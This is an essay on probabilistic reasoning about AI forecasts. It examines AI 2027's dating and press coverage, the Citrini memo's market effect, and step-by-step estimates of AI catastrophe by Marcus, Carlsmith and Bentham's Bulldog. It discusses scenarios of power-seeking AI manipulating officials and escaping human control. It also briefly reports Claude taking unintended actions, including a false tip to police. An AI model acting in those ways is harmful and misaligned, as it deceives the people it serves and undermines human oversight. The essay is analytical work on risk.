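But Alexander also wrote that they hoped it would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to explain exactly why they disagreed. A sceptic could fairly reply that detail makes a forecast feel plausible whether or not it deserves to. In the team's defence, the story may have corrected some readers who gave AGI by 2030 almost no chance only because they couldn't picture how it could happen.

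The way the team wrote the story could mislead even a careful reader. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they worked by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". Suppose a project has four stages, and each has a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of finishing a year late, regardless of the others. A writer who always chooses the likelier next step will produce a story without delays. That story has a probability of

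0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

and no other single sequence is as likely. But the chance of exactly one delay is 41%, because the delay can happen at any of the four stages. So the most likely sequence of events finishes a year earlier than the most likely finishing date. With ten stages, the story without delays has a probability of about 3%, and the project will on average be three years late.

A reader who checks such a story step by step will find nothing wrong with it, because each step is the more likely one. Kokotajlo's team had some protection against this problem because they estimated dates separately and threw out whole drafts. Still, their medians were later than the story's date, as we would expect if writers leave unlikely delays out of their plots.

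A choice that makes a story more convincing can also make it more probable, for example by leaving out a doubtful claim. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the AI never talks people into betraying their country. The team explain in a note on the website that they weren't sure even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, and that they knew such claims put readers off. Their AI instead wins over officials through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and they think the plot would still work if the AI were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist.

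### The newspapers and the moving date

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, then to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035 in the nine months after publication. Journalists noticed the shift toward later dates when the team released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025.

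A *Guardian* article, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opens by reporting that Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, the Irish Examiner version mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The business magazine *Inc.* was much less careful. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027", and adds that he now expects superintelligence in 2034.

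In the story, OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder around April 2027. The deaths come three years later, in only one of the two endings.

In January 2026, the team objected that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. They also complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post*, had compared their old mode with newer figures of a different kind, such as Kokotajlo's new medians or the new model's output with every setting at its median. They said some had also credited Kokotajlo with a forecast on the model's website that used Lifland's settings.

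The starting point makes a large difference. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, which is the team's convention.

| Forecaster | Change from old median to new median | Apparent change from the story's 2027 to new median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | about 2.5 years | about 3.5 years |
| Lifland | about 3.5 years | about 7.5 years |

More than half of Lifland's apparent change comes from comparing a mode with a median. A journalist who quoted the imaginary forecaster's mode of 2027 one year and her median of 2030 the next would report a three-year delay, even though the forecaster hadn't changed her mind.

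Still, the newspapers were right about the direction of the change. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both pushed their forecasts back by years, and an accurate headline would have said so. In the comments on the same post, a team member reports that they wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any error.

### Readers, title or presentation?

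The team isn't to blame for *Inc.*'s claim about April 2027, since reading either branch to the end would have shown that it was wrong.

The belief that the team expected AGI in 2027 is easier to understand. They put the year in the title, although they had considered "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no date. They introduced the story as their "best guess" and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". "Best guess" could mean a mode, a median or the most believable plot, but most people would probably assume that a best guess about a date is about as likely to be too early as too late.

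The website introduces the story as one of many possible futures, and the team explains in notes within the text that its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026 and again in October 2027. It compares forecasting beyond that point to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. But these warnings don't include the fact that the team expected AGI later than the story shows, which appeared in a footnote. The PDF's foreword includes the warning that "much of this is guesswork" but doesn't mention the later medians. The team added a plain statement about modes and medians to the website's introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In its January post, the team concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians "very prominently".

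Alexander was more candid in his launch post about how the date came about. The story had started from Kokotajlo's median, which then moved, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode "and because it would be annoying to change". That's understandable, but it means the project's most quotable number was partly left over from an earlier draft. A small table of medians at the top would have taken little work and prevented most of the confusion, so the presentation is more to blame than the readers.

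A person who mistakes a mode for a median is wrong about a date, but has not committed a conjunction fallacy. He may still have a sensible view of how likely the story is. The newspaper articles don't show whether he thinks an AI takeover through OpenBrain, a sham treaty and a chemical trigger is more probable than an AI takeover by any route.

If anything, the articles show readers doubting the outcome because one detail in the story had become less likely. "Delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" sounds like a retreat, but the team had not withdrawn their view that people will eventually build superintelligence and might do so soon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found the world moving about 70–90% as fast as the story, but later events can't settle how readers judged the story in 2025.

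### Did a story move the stock market?

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has succeeded and companies have used it to replace many of their office workers. Those workers have cut their spending, which has hurt other companies and led to a financial crisis. Citrini labelled the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

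On Monday 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 about 1%. Many commentators blamed the memo. If they were right, the memo would be an unusually costly example of a vivid story changing people's minds, and the label would have done little good.

The fall had other possible causes. On the previous Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and over the weekend he announced replacements, leaving businesses unsure what they would have to pay. Also on the Monday, IBM's shares fell sharply after Anthropic promoted its AI as a way to modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM customers still rely on. That was AI news, but it came from a product announcement rather than a story about 2028. The S&P 500 also falls by 1% several times in most years without a memo to prompt it.

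Shares in some of the companies the memo mentions, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell more than the market did, which is the best evidence that the memo mattered. It's hard to see why confusion over tariffs would hurt a food delivery service and a credit card company more than other companies. So the memo probably caused some selling, though nobody can say how much of the day's fall it explains.

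Even selling that the memo caused could have been reasonable. Many investors had worried that AI would disappoint. The memo described how they could lose money if it succeeded, and some may not have thought this through before. Suppose that such a crisis would cut share prices by 40%. If investors raised its probability by 2.5 percentage points, say from 2% to 4.5%, prices should fall by roughly

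0.025 × 40% = 1%

which is the size of the fall in the S&P 500. A change of 2.5 points is a modest response to a new argument, and whether it was too large depends on how good the argument was. Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, thought it was poor. In a rebuttal soon afterwards, it pointed to rising numbers of job advertisements for software engineers, and argued that businesses adopt new technology gradually and won't replace workers where computing power costs more than they do. If Citadel was right, investors who sold because of the memo had accepted a bad economic argument. People can do that without any help from vivid details.

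Others may have sold without believing the memo. An investor who thinks a memo is nonsense can still make money by selling before the people who take it seriously do. If enough investors reason this way, prices will fall even if nobody thinks a crisis has become more likely.

We can't tell from a share price which of these explanations is right, because the price reflects both investors' beliefs and their guesses about each other. A rebound wouldn't settle the matter either. Prices could recover because Citadel's rebuttal was convincing, because the fright wore off, or because short-term traders took their profits.

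Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned investors who hadn't seen the memo to read the full version, a plain half-page summary of its argument or something unrelated. All three groups would then estimate the probability that the S&P 500 will fall by at least 30% by mid-2028 for any reason, and guess what other investors would answer. Two further groups would read the plain summary first. One would then estimate the probability that the memo's whole sequence of events will happen and end in such a fall, and the other the probability of such a fall for any reason. Both would read the summary because the second group might otherwise give a low answer only for lack of having thought of the memo's scenario.

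| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Investors learned a new argument | The summary raises estimates about as much as the memo, except among people who already knew the argument |
| Investors traded on how others would react | Guesses about other investors rise, but people's own estimates don't |
| The vivid story added something beyond its argument | The memo raises estimates more than the summary |
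| Investors made a conjunction error | The group judging the whole sequence gives a higher probability than the group judging the fall alone |

More than one of these could be true. The third result wouldn't prove a conjunction error, because a vivid memo can make a crash seem too likely without anyone breaking the conjunction rule. Overestimating the chance of a crash would cost most investors more than a conjunction error would, because their losses depend on whether the market crashes, not on whether it crashes the way Citrini described.

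It is plausible but unproven that detailed AI scenarios have exploited the conjunction effect. The laboratory studies give good reason to expect that detail somewhat inflated readers' sense of how likely the scenarios were, and Alexander's stated hope suggests that at least one team wanted their forecast to feel more believable. But "AI 2027" clearly misled people only about its date, partly through its own presentation, and the Citrini memo may not have misled anyone through the conjunction effect. The clearest damage from detail in either case was to the reputation of "AI 2027", because people can easily remember the year in its title and hold it against those who chose it.

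## Can multiplying the steps make a scenario look too unlikely?

Gary Marcus's near-zero probability for "AI 2027" comes from a short calculation. He supposes that the story depends on eight critical conditions, that each has a 5% chance of coming true, and that they are independent of one another. The probability of the whole story is then

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus thinks 5% is generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous".

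He names several developments that he considers longshots, though not exactly eight. AI agents would have to become great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and someone would have to make them reliable. Researchers would have to invent "neuralese", a way for an AI to reason in its own internal code instead of in words. Governments would have to make very particular choices, machines would have to acquire very particular motives, and people would have to be defeated without fighting back.

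Marcus is right that the story, exactly as written, was always very improbable. If it had only 100 details that could have gone differently, and each was 90% likely given the ones before it, its probability would be about 1 in 38,000. But any forecast with that much detail is also very improbable, including one in which AI disappoints everybody and the companies go bankrupt. So a tiny probability for the exact story doesn't count against "AI 2027" in particular.

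Marcus brings up the Linda problem because people love vivid scenarios but are poor at estimating how likely they are. That is a good reason for readers to distrust their first impression of the story. But his figure is only a lower limit on the probability of a catastrophe by any route, so it doesn't help readers estimate that overall probability.

Several of Marcus's conditions also involve dates. If they all come true two years late, the scenario as written is false, but the danger is only delayed. Marcus accepts this, writing that one late longshot would push back the whole timeline.

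Marcus doesn't present 4 in 100 billion as the chance of an AI catastrophe, or use the calculation to dismiss the dangers of AI in general. In the same essay he calls the lack of preparation for superhuman AI a real problem, and says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI poses many real risks and presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He rejects extinction by 2030 mainly because he doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, and because nobody has convinced him that a superintelligence that tried would kill everyone.

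### Which longshots have come true?

Marcus wrote in 2025 that there was only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of that year, and he was right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that by then AIs were helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. But Marcus was wrong to think such agents would probably stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years.

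In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finished an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

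In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI by itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, this part of the story is five months ahead of schedule, even though its first step came late.

The agents are still much weaker at research that requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

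Nobody has made AI agents fully reliable either. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus points out that machines still make things up. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists some of the unintended actions that Anthropic found Claude had taken, such as giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. But AI still sped up research at Anthropic, so full reliability may not be necessary, at least for this part of the scenario.

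It is too early to judge most of the other longshots. In the story, an AI that never stops learning appears in January 2027, neuralese follows a few months later, and converted car factories produce robots later still. Whether an AI has "drives" depends so much on what the word means that both sides could claim to have been right.

One late success among eight longshots is weak evidence against the 5% figures. If all eight had a 5% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one would come true is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The success is stronger evidence against the assumption of independence, because an AI that speeds up AI research makes it more likely that somebody will invent neuralese or a new way of learning. That is how the later inventions happen in the story, and Marcus wrote that everything later in it depends on the research agents. He assumed independence "for simplicity",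 but the assumption greatly changes the answer.

### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. His article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", divided the contest into six stages that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

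By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put his chance at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky used this forecast as his main example when he described the multiple-stage fallacy that month. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", since people can commit it while warning others about the conjunction fallacy. He thinks three faults usually combine to produce it:

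- People don't properly condition the probability of each stage on the success of the earlier ones.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it.
- They give every stage a middling probability, so they can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objects to the 25%. If Trump survived months of scrutiny and the early primaries, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead imagined the weak candidate of August somehow reaching the fifth stage.

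The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders had seen Trump's results and polls, while Silver's 50% had to cover every way Trump might have survived the first four stages, including narrowly. If Silver had used 75% for the last two stages combined and left the others unchanged, his forecast would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Silver later suggested that 10–12% would have been a fair starting estimate. To reach 12%, he would have needed about 63% for each of the first four stages, even with a combined 75% for the last two. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubts that Silver would have revised his figure if Trump had lost.

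Silver's forecast had other problems besides the stages. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) summarises his own account of the mistake, in which he said that his team had turned subjective odds into percentages without a statistical model. They had little data to build one, because the current nomination process dates only from 1972. But Wang notes that polls had clearly pointed to Trump for a long time. Silver could have compared his 2% with them and asked why the two disagreed so much.

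### Stages that succeed or fail together

A made-up example shows how much dependence can matter. A scenario has four stages, and the forecaster doesn't know whether conditions are favourable. In half of the possible worlds they are, and each stage has a 90% chance. In the other half, each stage has a 10% chance. Each stage therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four as if they were independent gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The table follows 20,000 such worlds.

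| After stage | Favourable worlds left | Unfavourable worlds left | Chance of passing this stage after passing the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 100 | 82% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 10 | 89% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1 | 90% |

All four stages succeed in 6,562 of the 20,000 worlds, or about 33%. That is more than five times the result of multiplying the stages' individual chances, which are still 50% each. Passing the first stage is evidence that the world is favourable, and in a favourable world the second stage will probably succeed too, even though the first doesn't cause it to.

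A forecaster who knows all this can still adjust too little. She might raise her estimates for the later stages from 50% to 60%, 65% and 70%, which feels like a big concession. Her answer would be about 14%, less than half the correct one. Yudkowsky thinks this is common even among people who understand conditional probability, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

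The same effect can transform Marcus's result without changing any of his 5% figures. Suppose that in one possible world out of 20, AI is much easier to improve and harder to control than he believes, and each of his eight conditions has an 81% chance. In the other 19 worlds each has a 1% chance. The average for each condition is still exactly 5%. But the chance that all eight come true is now

0.81⁸ / 20 ≈ 0.9%

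which is more than 200 million times his answer. These numbers are no better supported than his, and a sceptic may think that one world in 20 is far too many. But then the argument is about how likely such a world is, and multiplying eight separate longshots doesn't help to settle it. Dependence also can't raise the result above 5%, because the whole story can't be more probable than any one of its conditions.

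Dependence between steps sometimes makes a story less likely than simple multiplication suggests. If an early step frightens governments into halting AI development, the later steps become harder. Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's findings by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If anyone acts on that call, one step in their story will have made the next less likely.

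Computers can do some of the conditioning that people find difficult. Lifland and colleagues have a model that simulates many possible futures. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of these futures had AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. After METR's report, the team kept only the futures that matched METR's estimates. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. When the team also required a slower speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later again. People's reluctance to change their minds doesn't affect these calculations, but a model that gave so little probability to what actually happened may be wrong in other ways too.

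A surprise is also evidence about whom to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that most people expected too little, including the "superforecasters" with the best records on world events, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. So a sceptic who imagines that three steps he thought unlikely have happened should also imagine that the people who predicted them understand something he doesn't, and give more weight to their opinion of the fourth. How much more depends on the subject, because someone can be right about how quickly AI will learn to code and still be wrong about whether it will try to seize power.

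### Stages nobody has to pass

Arbital notes that Trump never had to survive the sixth of Silver's stages, because he won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a fight at the convention. Removing the sixth stage would have doubled Silver's forecast to about 3%. Yudkowsky, writing before the contest was over, thought that including an unnecessary stage had played no critical role in the forecast, though he had often seen this fault elsewhere.

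This matters more for Marcus's calculation if someone applies it to AI catastrophe in general. "AI 2027" includes neuralese, but an AI that reasons in ordinary words might also escape human control. A critic who wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe has to remove every condition that catastrophe doesn't require, or add the probabilities of the other routes to it.

### Cautious numbers, rash answers

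A forecaster can also go wrong by avoiding high probabilities for individual steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 97% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The plan then has a 74% chance of success. Someone who feels uncomfortable giving any step more than 80% will put the plan's chance at 11% at most.

Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. In late March 2016, the market price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and, if he did, an 80% chance that he would win at the convention. Many careful people would hesitate to give such high figures for a candidate who had already surprised them so often. But putting both at 50% would give him only a 25% chance of the nomination, which was a much bolder claim in March.

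A forecaster should get the same answer however she divides a scenario into stages. If she gives a stage 50% and then splits it into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Someone who gives every stage 50% halves his estimate each time he splits one. Yudkowsky warns that a person who already wants to reject a claim will be tempted to list more stages.

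This complicates the laboratory finding that people overestimate chains of events. In Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles, everyone could calculate the true probability of each draw, so multiplying them gave the correct answer. The physicians who gave a sequence too high a probability had only guessed the probability of each step. Their answers were inconsistent, but the product of their guesses wasn't necessarily more accurate than their estimate for the whole sequence.

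### Jeff Kaufman's defence

The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong, given each a probability and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied on his blog, jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016).

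He had in fact conditioned his estimates, as he explained in a footnote to the original post. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered whether simulating a revived person would be too expensive, and gave this a low probability because computing would probably be very cheap if technology ever got that far.

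Kaufman had left out other routes because he considered them negligible. He gave less than a 0.1% chance to reviving the frozen body instead of scanning and simulating the brain, because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. He also denied looking for reasons to say no. He wanted cryonics to work, and before calculating he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

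He did concede that it is hard to imagine several successes and fully absorb what they would mean. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to work through the same kind of change for about 30 separate estimates.

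He argues more broadly that breaking a forecast into steps usually helps. It makes people think about each thing that has to go right, which counters their overoptimism about plans. He also points out that businesses regularly use the method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the total.

The business example is a good one, but businesses can measure their conditional probabilities, which forecasters of unique events can't do. Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop, 200 put something in their basket and 50 of those pay. The shop's figures are 20% for the first step and 25% for the second, which multiply to 5%. The 25% is already a conditional probability, because the shop measured it only among people who had put something in their basket. Nobody can measure how often AI takeovers succeed among civilisations that have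 built superintelligence.

Kaufman's defence also shows why the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can be unfair. The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and each probability is correct given the earlier stages. A forecaster who tries to do this hasn't made a logical mistake, even if the product is tiny. To show that the answer is too low, a critic has to identify a stage that isn't necessary or a probability that should be higher, and give reasons.

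### The same trick with "or"

People who fear an AI catastrophe can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to it. Suppose there are 20 routes, no two of which can happen together. If each has a probability of 0.1%, the total is 2%. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 1%, so someone might give each route 1%, which still sounds cautious, and arrive at 20%. Adding more routes raises the total further, just as adding more stages lowers the probability of a chain.

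Often nobody writes down any probabilities, and the total seems high just because the list is long. Each route also has its own necessary steps, which are easy to forget when the route takes up only one line in the list.

Wrongly assuming independence makes the chain in the earlier example look too unlikely. The same mistake would make a disaster look too likely if the four stages were instead separate routes to it, any one of which was enough. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. But in the unfavourable worlds, where each route has only a 10% chance, all four usually fail together, so at least one succeeds in only 13,438 of the 20,000 worlds, or about 67%.

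The two tricks are closely related, because a list of steps that must all succeed is also a list of ways to fail. The first version of Kaufman's estimates included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He later fixed that, but Yudkowsky still thought he was getting a low answer by unpacking failure into a long list. A sceptic about AI catastrophe who lists eight necessary conditions has likewise unpacked "no catastrophe" into eight possibilities, and support theory predicts that this will make "no catastrophe" seem more likely.

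### When do steps help?

Breaking a forecast into steps works best when people have evidence about each step that they don't have about the whole. An online shop has this evidence, and so does an engineer who knows how often each part of a machine fails. Forecasts of AI catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, have to rely on judgment for most steps. Forecasters can still avoid the worst errors by using a few broad stages, including only those the outcome requires, and separately estimating the chance that the outcome happens some other way.

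For such forecasts, the steps may be more useful for finding a disagreement than for calculating a total. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 30%. Comparing their steps may show that they agree about how soon AI will automate AI research and differ mainly about whether people could stop a system that turned against them. They can then look for evidence on that question. METR's study of Anthropic was useful in this way because it measured one development that Marcus had called a longshot, rather than assessing all of "AI 2027".

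A forecaster should also estimate the outcome directly before she multiplies the steps. If her direct estimate is 20% and the steps multiply to 1%, she has made a mistake, but not necessarily in the direct estimate. To check, she can merge neighbouring steps and estimate each pair as one event. If the product rises from 1% to 10%, she probably set the probabilities of the later steps too low. If it stays near 1%, she has a better reason to lower the 20%.

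## How do step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe hold up?

Marcus multiplied the probabilities of events from one story. Other writers multiply the probabilities of broad premises, such as "people build AI systems capable of taking power" and "nobody manages to stop them". An AI takeover doesn't require neuralese, but nearly every route to one requires that somebody build a dangerous system. A low product for broad premises is therefore evidence that a takeover itself is unlikely, provided that the premises are necessary and the numbers are sound.

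### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically worsens the futures open to humanity, whether or not it kills everyone.

His premises are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

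| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
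| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises are true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the 5% is now mainly of historical interest. Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely, but setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to only 9.9%. Most of the room for disagreement is in the next three premises, which concern whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people can contain unsafe ones.

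Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Did the format produce the 5%?

Nate Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought its 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so they will end up near 1.6% (1 in 64) with six steps and 12.5% (1 in 8) with three. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which falls between the two, came mostly from the multi-step format.

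There is some evidence that the format didn't produce Carlsmith's answer. He gave a reason for each probability, and the probabilities aren't all close to 50%. He also wrote a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the format had produced his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

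Carlsmith replied that an argument with too few steps can hide how many things have to be true. His example is a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. Judging this as a single event would be a mistake. He thinks a forecaster must be able to choose steps that match how many separate things an outcome requires. If one underlying fact would make several steps more likely, that fact should be a step itself.

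One such fact might be whether Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that he is, an 80% chance of catastrophe if so, and a 2% chance if not. Her total is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%

and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that Yudkowsky is right. She could easily miss this if she judged six premises one at a time.

Soares's objection is a good reason to suspect that six-step estimates are too low, but that format can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He accepted that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% must reflect a real disagreement about AI.

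Part of that disagreement is about warnings. Soares thinks that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a warning first. If it did, he expects people would waste it, as he thinks they wasted Covid's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith had some sympathy with the first point and was considering raising his fifth number. But he thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, there would be a worldwide backlash, and perhaps bans on research.

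### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a low estimate in a similar way when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this and estimated how likely each was to work if the earlier ones had failed.

| What could save humanity | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
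|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

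He doesn't find this number reassuring, because he thinks it means a reader is much more likely to die because of a misaligned AI than in a car accident.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it, because he made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

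Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky also work, replied that a forecaster can mean to condition on earlier failures and still not do it properly. His best evidence is that Bentham's Bulldog gave reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for behaviour that people like, as a reason to expect both ordinary training and better methods to work. But the better methods matter only if ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, has already failed. This objection succeeds, so the second 70% is probably too high.

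Harms also criticises the 60% probability given to shutting AI down after a near miss. For that to happen, he says, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%.

This is less convincing, because Harms has split one step into five and given each a middling probability, which is the method he is criticising. Some of the five also aren't independent, since governments that have united against an AI must have noticed it. And in the version of this step that he and Bentham's Bulldog agreed on, a ban has to last only until researchers solve alignment. Harms makes a stronger point when he notes that the AI has to be powerful enough to count as superintelligent, yet weak enough for people to catch it and shut it down.

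### A 1% risk every year

Harms objects most strongly to a remark that there is considerable uncertainty about many steps if one takes "the outside view on each step". He thinks this leads people to choose a number because it sounds cautious, without working out what the world would be like by that step. In his example, humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Somebody who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving that year. If he gives every year 99%, the chance of doom within the century is

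1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But if people had already lived with superintelligence for 67 years, they would have good evidence that it was safe, so 99% would probably be too low an estimate of their chance of avoiding catastrophe in the next year. If the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total risk over the century would be only about 9.5%.

The example isn't evidence that Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate is too low. The mistake makes doom look too likely in the example, whereas it would make his estimate too low, but only if he made it.

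### What does the 2.6% cover?

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five steps leave out. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, one hostile AI might do great harm even if most are safe, or humans might gradually lose power because they can't compete. Bentham's Bulldog had already put the chance of people using AI to cause a similar disaster at about 8%. Adding that to 2.6% gives roughly 10%, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate for AI catastrophe in general leaves out most of the risk he estimated.

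It is also misleading to compare the 2.6% with the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Two of the five safeguards involve people never building it or shutting it down. Without those two, his numbers give

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%

which is the fairer comparison. Harms makes a related point when he argues that much of the hope Bentham's Bulldog places in bans really supports the book's case for one. The two sides still disagree enormously, since 7% is nowhere near certainty.

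Harms would prefer only two steps: whether people build superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. That would prevent the double counting, but it would put most of the disagreement into one number. Critics would find it harder to see where that number came from.

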